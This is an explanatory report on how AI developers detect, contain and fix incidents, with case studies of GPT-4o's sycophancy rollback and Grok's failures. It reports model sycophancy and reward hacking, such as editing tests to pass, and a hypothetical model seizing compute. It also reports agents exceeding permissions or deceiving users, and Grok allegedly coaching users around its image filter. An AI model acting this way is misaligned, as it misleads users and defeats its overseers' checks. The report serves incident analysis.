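# How AI developers handle incidents, from deployment to re-release, and why later models repeat earlier failures

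## The stages from deployment to re-release

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI test their AI systems before release, but the systems still fail in use. Users ask for things the testers never tried, attackers look for weak points, and developers keep adding tools and updates after launch. When a failure does harm, the developer has to detect it, limit the damage, find the cause, make changes and put the system back into service. The incident cycle is the full sequence from deployment through detection, reporting and remediation to re-release.

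Developers also replace their models, often within months, with newly trained ones. A fix that works well on the current model may not carry over to its successor, so the same failure can return even if the developer handled the original incident competently.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early written description of the process. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and found very little public work on what a developer should do once a released model misbehaves. They based their process on a US government guide to computer security incidents and divided it into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They focused on catastrophic risk and covered only models that the developer or a partner serves to customers, since access to those models can be restricted. Most of the measures can't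 be enforced once anyone can download a model.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Published definitions differ on whether "incident" also includes near misses.

In December 2016, Uber was testing self-driving cars in San Francisco when a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of them running a red light. Uber blamed the person monitoring the car and suspended them. Two months later, Fortune (2017) relayed a New York Times report that the cars' mapping software had missed at least six red lights. The Times based its report on internal documents and two anonymous employees.

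The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers and researchers build mostly from news reports, lists this as an incident. It defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites the red lights as an example of near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a narrower definition, which *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces. Under this definition, an AI incident is an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard. The red lights were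 therefore a hazard, since the cars hit nobody. Laws in Europe and the United States define even narrower categories and set reporting deadlines for them.

For an event to count as near harm, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. The plain definition of near miss above has no such requirement. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not. The guide also normally leaves out errors that stay inside testing. Both rules are sensible for a catalogue of public events, but they exclude many failures that developers catch themselves, some of which are as instructive as the ones that got through.

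The guide calls a new event a variant of a known one if both involve the same AI system and have similar causes and harms. A newly trained successor is arguably a different system, so if it repeats its predecessor's failure, editors following this rule would probably open a new record and, if they think it useful, link it to the old one.

### From release to re-release

A developer has to arrange much of its response to an incident before the incident happens. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers model likely threats, set thresholds that trigger a response, write a response plan, and agree with customers on a fallback in case the model goes offline. The plan should also specify who may act. One of their examples is Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

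At release, the developer should record the exact model version, its configuration and the approvals it received. Much of the public part of this record is in the system card, a document that reports the model's tests and known risks. Readers can compare one model's card with the next to look for changes if the developer ran the same tests on both.

Automated monitors are the first way developers detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers: fast classifiers that screen requests and answers, slower ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of the logs. People also catch many incidents, and they reported 38.3% of those in a study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites. The public learned of Uber's red-light incident from someone else's camera footage. Whoever notices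 the failure, the developer needs the inputs, the outputs and the identifier of the model version involved. A product name is not enough, because the version behind it can change.

A report then has to reach someone who can act on it. An analyst inside the company passes it up to the head of security, while a user, researcher or journalist outside may tell the developer, a regulator or a public database. Early reports tend to be incomplete and are sometimes wrong, so Sidhu and colleagues propose filing initial, follow-up and final reports under one identifier. The reporter would mark key facts, such as dates, as known, estimated or unknown.

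Triage means separating alerts about real incidents from false alarms and harmless events, such as authorised security tests, and deciding which incidents to handle first. A security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems around the clock, usually does the sorting. If the monitors raise too many false alarms, the team stops treating alerts as urgent, so it should log the number of false alarms. It should also log the severity it assigned to each real incident.

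Containment stops the harm from spreading while the cause is still unknown. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- restricting features, for example by filtering outputs
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

A developer can also roll users back to an earlier version. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, which the developer may not know. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model once many customers have built products on it. The developer needs to log the time of each restriction, or investigators will later struggle to separate the effect of the emergency measure from that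 of the fix.

Engineers diagnose the incident, with help from outside investigators in serious cases. They reconstruct the event from logs of what the system read and did, and from records of recent changes to its instructions, safeguards and permissions. The cause can be the training data, the setting (such as a web page with hidden instructions, or access to a tool the system did not need) or a simple misreading of the request. O'Brien and colleagues also ask why the developer's own risk assessment missed the problem, a question that is easy to skip. The written finding should cover both the cause and the reason it was missed. A wrong diagnosis leads developers to fix the wrong thing. If human error had really explained the red lights, replacing staff might have been enough, and the mapping software would have stayed as it was.

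Remediation is whatever the developer changes to stop the failure. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a user gets a model's help in designing a dangerous pathogen. They classify closing the user's account as containment, and altering the model so that it no longer gives anyone such help as remediation. The developer should record what it changed and where in the system.

Validation checks that the repair has removed the failure and has not caused a new one. O'Brien and colleagues say that outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) should ideally take part. The most lasting product of this step is a regression test, which is built from a past failure and run on every later version. The practice comes from ordinary software, where old bugs tend to return when someone rewrites the code around them. A language model's answers vary between runs, so its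 regression tests often have to measure how frequently a behaviour occurs and compare that with a limit the developer set in advance.

Before re-release, someone with the authority to refuse should sign off on the evidence. Commercial pressure is strongest at this stage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts guaranteeing customers a minimum uptime should make exceptions for emergencies, so that the developer does not rush a dangerous model back into service. Customers and regulators also need to know what happened, and a published report on what failed, why, and what the developer changed lets outsiders check the account.

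The last task in *Deployment corrections* is to "integrate lessons throughout the organization", which means reviewing the incident afterwards, revising threat models and security processes, and sharing findings with other companies. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer goes further. It shuts down a model that has been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, cancels planned training runs on it, and holds back its earlier models until it knows whether they can do the same. Roughly the same caution makes sense for successor models, but the paper's general list of follow-up steps does not include a permanent test that the next model has to pass. Without one, the people training that model could easily miss a lesson recorded only in a security team's threat model.

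Outsiders can't easily tell how closely companies follow any such procedure. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Some also described tests after launch to catch regressions. Internal practice may be better or worse than these documents suggest.

### Where a fix can sit

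An AI product is a model surrounded by other software, and a developer can intervene at several layers. The choice of layer affects what happens when a newly trained model replaces the old one.

| Layer | What the developer changes | What happens with a newly trained successor |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training, adjusted by further training | No automatic inheritance: the successor has its own weights, and someone has to repeat the work |
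| Training data and reward signals | The examples a model learns from and the scoring that training reinforces | Carries over only if the team uses the corrected data and scoring again; a shared training process can make that the default |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | Carries over only if someone keeps the instruction in the successor's prompt |
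| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs that screen requests and answers | Stay in place automatically if the successor runs behind them, though someone should recheck their settings |
| Routing | The software that decides which model handles a request | The software stays, but someone has to place the successor in its rules |
| Tool permissions | What the system may reach or do, such as browsing, running code or deleting files | Stay in place if the successor runs in the same environment; someone has to set them again for a new product |

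Changing the weights may be the deepest repair for the current model, but it is also the one most certain to be lost when the developer trains a new model from scratch. The developer can still reuse the corrected examples, scoring rules and tests behind the repair. Some "new" models are old ones with more training, so they start with the fix, although the added training can weaken it. Even on the current model, the repair may be shallower than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human ratings of a model's answers, a standard method, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

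Reward signals can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting how the developer grades it instead of doing what it was asked. For example, a model asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might edit the tests instead. The developer can close that loophole in one grader, but will probably train the next model on new tasks with new graders, some of which will have loopholes too.

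During an incident, developers tend to work on the outer layers because they can rewrite a prompt or tighten a filter in hours, whereas retraining and testing a model takes longer. Such fixes can remain in place when the model changes, but they do not alter the model's own tendency, so a business customer who uses the same model with a different prompt may see the old behaviour. A filter may also stop working after a model change, because the developer tuned it to the way one model writes and the next may phrase the same harmful answer differently. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating monitoring thresholds after every model update.

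Whether a lesson lasted therefore depends on details that a bare announcement of a fix leaves out. Four questions bring them out:

1. What failed?
2. What did the developer change, and at which layer?
3. Did the failure become a standing test that later versions have to pass?
4. What did the next model do?

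## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users, April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company published two accounts of what had failed and what it would change. It later measured the same behaviour in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, so outsiders can check, at least in part, whether the lesson carried over to the next model generation.

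Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth or of the user's own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", which makes sycophancy closely related to reward hacking. If the people rating a model's answers like praise, flattering answers get good scores whether or not they are useful.

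Researchers test for more than one kind of sycophancy. In one common test, the model answers a factual question correctly, and the tester replies "Are you sure?" to see whether it backs down. Other tests present personal or moral dilemmas and record whether the model simply endorses the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, or accepts a mistaken framing of the problem. The study *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses both kinds of test. Most complaints about GPT-4o were that it praised users too readily, which a model could do even if it held firm on factual questions.

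### From release to rollback

Most of the dates come from the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The shorter account is *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its date appears on a copy in the company's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday, April 25:** The update reached all users.
- **Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27:** Staff watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
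- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began a rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.
- **Tuesday, April 29:** The first account appeared.
- **Friday, May 2:** The second account appeared.

OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected users to find the change subtle, but they easily noticed it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on the company's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the withdrawal, relays a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

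OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its two accounts of the incident, OpenAI did not describe any particular person who came to harm, though it acknowledged in the first that sycophantic answers can cause distress. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so serious harm to a few of them would have been hard to spot in overall usage figures.

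### How the training went wrong

Each major update to GPT-4o repeated the later stages of training. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. When the signals rank answers differently, their relative weights determine which answer scores highest overall.

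The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Giving such a signal enough weight can reward flattery even if nobody intends to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60.

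OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but its explanation has the same form. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

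OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. A firmer diagnosis would require retraining the model without each change in turn and measuring the difference, but OpenAI reported no such experiment in either account. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is therefore a plausible but unproven main cause. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed only an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found that account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

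### Why the tests let it through

The second account also explains why OpenAI's own checks missed the problem, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. None of the four kinds of check that OpenAI had before launch stopped the update.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the offline evaluations in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm.

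In small A/B tests, the company gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had also used in training. If training on those ratings had taught the model to win approval, that fault would have improved its test results.

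The remaining check was a group of experienced staff who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI gave this kind of warning too little weight in its launch process.

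### What OpenAI promised

The second account lists six changes:

- treat behaviour such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- in some cases, add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before its release
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
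- improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. These would serve as a regression test if they were run on every later model. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when using feedback, to revise its training methods and system prompts, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

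In its second account, OpenAI said it had also learned that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fix that went further than April's change to the system prompt. OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5.

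OpenAI reported two measurements of sycophancy. The first was an offline test using fixed messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad answer. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model, which replaced it, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040. The second measurement used a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

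These figures are good evidence that OpenAI applied the lesson to its next generation of models, and they count against any claim that fixes always disappear when a developer changes models. However, the baseline was the GPT-4o of summer 2025, so the card has no score for the withdrawn April version. OpenAI also did not state whether the offline test used the same grader as the training. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to satisfy that grader, and the offline test would overstate the improvement. The results from live traffic are more reassuring because real users wrote the messages, but OpenAI gave only the relative change, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

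Although GPT-5 was better in some respects, its fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of disallowed content involving threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI said its researchers had reviewed the sexual-exploitation failures by hand and found them low in severity, and it promised improvements in both categories.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but some users missed the older model, and the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. For about six months, subscribers could still choose the model with the worse sycophancy score, and those who did so did not benefit from the fix in GPT-5.

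OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users found it too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum, reproduces the notice, in which OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy but gave no figures. If that is right, the company was now running the kind of check it had lacked in April, and on a similar update. The user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers, but a single complaint is weak evidence.

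### Users in distress

OpenAI took longer to apply the lesson about personal advice to its models. At GPT-5's launch, it said it was still working on ways to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. On October 3 it updated ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two tests, one for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and one for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

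GPT-5.1 came next, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives new results for the same two versions of GPT-5. The scores below show how well each model avoided answers that break OpenAI's policies. Higher scores are better.

| Test and date of publication | GPT-5, August 15 | GPT-5, October 3 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, October | 0.273 | 0.926 | not yet released |
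| Mental health, November | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance, October | 0.507 | 0.976 | not yet released |
| Emotional reliance, November | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

The improvement between August and October is very large, but the tests probably exaggerate it. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was likely to score poorly. Because OpenAI left GPT-4o out of both comparisons, the results can't show whether the August GPT-5 treated people in distress better or worse than its predecessor.

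GPT-5.1 Instant then lost some of the October gains. In the November results it failed about 12% of the mental health cases, up from 6% for the October model, and 5.5% of the emotional reliance cases, up from 1.4%. The test conversations are deliberately hard, so the failure rates in ordinary use would be far lower. Early A/B tests suggested slightly better behaviour on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI described the regressions as slight, released the model, and said it would keep investigating.

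Results differed for the reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its score rose from 0.466 to 0.684 on mental health but fell from 0.812 to 0.785 on emotional reliance in the offline test. Live traffic, however, showed an improvement on emotional reliance, this time with high confidence.

The August model's emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.688 between the two documents, although the model was the same. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. This rise in the score is several times larger than the difference between the October model and GPT-5.1 Instant, so models can safely be compared only within one document.

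### The sycophancy score after GPT-5

OpenAI did not repeat the sycophancy test in the GPT-5.1 addendum, even though it described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. By September 2026 the flagship was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on safety, health, hallucination and alignment, but none of them contains a sycophancy score. OpenAI may well still run the test internally, but these documents don't show whether Astra is more or less sycophantic than GPT-5.

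The tests for users in distress did continue, in a new form. A simulated user now holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies, and graders check every reply instead of only the last one. This suits the problem better, since a chatbot can reinforce someone's false beliefs gradually. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and that two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no significant change. It also warned that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

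For some other failures, OpenAI does use past cases as regression tests. It collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats the error. It also reruns known jailbreaks, prompts that got earlier models to break their rules. A similar test for sycophancy could replay the conversations that users complained about in April 2025.

Independent evidence suggests that sycophancy remains common across the industry. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, on 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy over several turns of conversation. The best performer, xAI's Grok 4.6, failed 26.2% of them, so both OpenAI models failed more than a quarter. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed 64.4%. GPT-4o was not tested, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's models have improved since then.

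*FIGS* also helps to explain why OpenAI keeps having to adjust its models' warmth. It used another 110 scenarios to test whether models still gave support when it was appropriate. When the researchers added a system prompt that put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in every model, but failures to give deserved support rose. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 25.5%, and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt like the one OpenAI rushed out on April 27 can reduce flattery quickly, but it may make the model cold. A developer that tests only for sycophancy would miss this until users complained that the model had become too formal.

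### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise to explain known limitations. The GPT-5.1 addendum lists the model's regressions, including some on emotional reliance. For GPT-5, OpenAI also kept its promise to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and it published their design and results. For the warmer version of GPT-5, the only evidence is OpenAI's own statement, and the public documents for GPT-5.1 and Astra include no sycophancy scores.

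There is some evidence that OpenAI's offline tests have improved. Before releasing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran its collections of hard cases and also estimated how often each model would produce disallowed content in conversations like those of real users. Outsiders still can't judge the quality of the hard cases. When GPT-5.1 came out, Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the hard cases test beyond the names of the categories.

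The promise to block launches over bad behaviour is harder to assess. OpenAI confirmed that its mental health and emotional reliance tests had become part of the safety review before release. It did not publish the score at which it would stop a launch, and it released GPT-5.1 Instant despite lower scores on both. Without a threshold published in advance, readers can't tell whether this was a reasonable decision about a small decline or a smaller version of the April mistake. For Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that can block even internal use, but it did so after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the tests it describes mostly cover agents that exceed their permissions or deceive their users.

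There is almost no public evidence of whether OpenAI has kept its other promises. Only OpenAI knows how much weight its expert testers now have, or how it balances thumbs-up ratings against its other reward signals. Users' approval still has some influence on the product, since OpenAI trained the router that chooses between GPT-5's models partly on which answers users prefer. OpenAI promised the alpha phase only "in some cases", so launching one model without it would not break the promise.

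## Grok's repeated failures and the changes made after each, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI traced the GPT-4o incident to training and changed how it trained the next model, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly fixed its chatbot Grok by changing the instructions and software around the model. Grok replies publicly when users of the social network X tag @grok in a post, so outsiders often see its failures as soon as they happen.

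Grok had three large failures between May 2025 and January 2026: unprompted remarks about South Africa, antisemitic posts, and sexualised images of real people. Only a failure with the same cause as an earlier one shows that the developer did not retain a lesson. SpaceX bought Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026, and xAI has since used the names SpaceXAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### Remarks about South Africa, May 2025

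For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", and said it had reversed the edit. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* complained that the explanation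 raised more questions, and that nobody outside knew who had tampered with Grok.

Gonzales, writing for eWeek, listed three remedies that xAI promised:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code
- review code changes more strictly
- monitor Grok around the clock

*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. If both explanations are right, the same cause produced two incidents in about three months, and whatever xAI did after the first still let someone change the prompt without approval. This would be the clearest case in Grok's history of xAI failing to learn from an earlier incident.

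Grok also questioned the established death toll of the Holocaust that week. xAI did not say at the time whether the same edit was the cause.

### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and generalising about people with Jewish surnames. That evening xAI said through Grok's X account that it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the statement, which also credited X's users with helping xAI identify such problems quickly. xAI also paused Grok's replies.

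xAI published a fuller account with its apology. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* and The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* both quote from it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code "upstream" of the @grok bot, meaning code that runs before the model writes its reply. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions the company had stopped using. These changed how the bot interpreted posts by X users and made it "susceptible" to them, even when they contained extremist views.

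Grok reads the company's instructions together with the posts under discussion, so the old instructions could change its replies without any change to its weights. xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update was live for 16 hours, until roughly 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI then removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt, none of which changed the model itself.

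Musk's comments fit this account poorly. On July 9 he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a July 12 post in which he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and said the next foundation model, the base on which xAI builds Grok, should be much better.

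Outside observers disagreed too. Willison guessed that the problem came from the published prompt, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. He then added an objection from Ian Bicking, who found it credulous to blame a prompt update and contrasted Grok with other models.

Both explanations could be partly right. The instructions may have triggered a tendency that the model had already learned. If so, deleting them stopped the posts but left the tendency in place. xAI could have tested this by running the same posts through Grok with and without the old instructions, and through another company's model with those instructions.

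The July failure was a partial repeat of May's. In May someone bypassed the review, while in July an update had an effect that xAI said it did not expect. In both cases, a change to Grok's instructions reached the public before anyone at xAI caught its effects. The May remedies should have made a repeat less likely, but a review of prompt edits can miss a code change that puts old lines back, and publishing the prompt doesn't help if the model receives text that isn't in the published version. Round-the-clock monitoring should have helped whatever the cause, yet the update stayed live for 16 hours. A more useful safeguard would have been a regression test that ran Grok on provocative threads after every change to the prompt or the code that assembles it.

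### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after it paused the bot. If the cause was independent of the model, as xAI maintained, the company had no reason to delay. Musk's diagnosis, which he posted three days after the release, would have been a good reason to test the new model for the same behaviour first.

Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at rival Anthropic, called this "reckless". He also pointed to cases in which Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before giving its own on political subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. This failure was new and doesn't show that xAI had forgotten anything from May or July. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests and warned on its *Grok 4* page that the model was less aligned than others in the same range,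 with higher risks of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the release. xAI wrote that it had trained or otherwise adjusted the model to refuse harmful requests, deceive less and be more politically objective on controversial questions. The last of these at least bears on the earlier incidents. But people had been using the model for six weeks by then, so the card could not inform anyone's decision to adopt it at launch.

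### Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok's third large failure was in image editing. xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, and late that month many discovered that they could tag Grok under someone's photo and ask it to undress the person. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* (Gold, 2026) traces the trend to adult-content creators who used Grok to market themselves. Others almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not consented.

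AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated from December 25 to January 1. Of the images of people, 53% showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, but Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* notes that Google's Gemini model judged the ages, so that figure is approximate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,338 that depicted children.

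On January 1, an X user complained that the feature did not protect children, and an xAI employee thanked them and said the team was looking into it. The company's main defence was to blame users. It said it removed illegal material, suspended accounts and worked with the police, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reports researchers' response that full nudity was rare and that the main problem was minors in revealing clothing and sexual poses. Musk's statement could therefore be true without covering most of the harm.

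xAI later described the users as people who had deliberately worked around its safeguards. This may be true of some, but in December short, ordinary requests in public threads were often enough. Virginia's attorney general, who sued the company in November 2026, alleges that it left out safeguards that most large developers use. One source told CNN that Musk had resisted guardrails inside xAI, and several members of its small safety team had left in the preceding weeks.

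On this evidence, the image failure had a different cause from the earlier ones. It did not require a stray instruction, because xAI had given millions of people a powerful feature with weak limits. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Virginia quotes xAI's published prompt materials, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Publishing prompts, as xAI had promised in May, let outsiders criticise them, but it could achieve little unless someone at xAI acted on the criticism.

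### The January fix and later tests

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Virginia alleges that this merely made the abuse profitable. By January 14 researchers were seeing Grok refuse more often, or produce a toned-down picture of nobody in particular. Soon afterwards, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reports, X blocked all users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked the creation of such images from scratch, but only in countries where they are illegal.

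These measures restricted what the image tool could do and who could use it, but they were incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to IBTimes Australia's *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok Spicy Mode Deepfakes*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform, though images made before a fix can stay online after it.

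Virginia's investigators ran the most recent test shortly before the state sued on November 23. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* summarises the complaint. Using a test account, the investigators got Grok to turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images. When a filter blocked one request, Grok explained which words had triggered it and wrote alternatives that worked. If this is accurate, the language model was helping users get past xAI's filter.

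In *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, Gantert (2026) reports that the company says it automatically screens every prompt and finished image and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also sued some users. Both sides could be right, since a filter can check everything and still miss a lot. The most helpful figures would be the share of a fixed set of abusive requests that succeeded in January and the share that succeeds now, but neither side has published them.

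The February and November findings suggest that xAI never fully fixed the problem, and they are poor evidence that it lost a working fix when it changed models.

### The regulators' response

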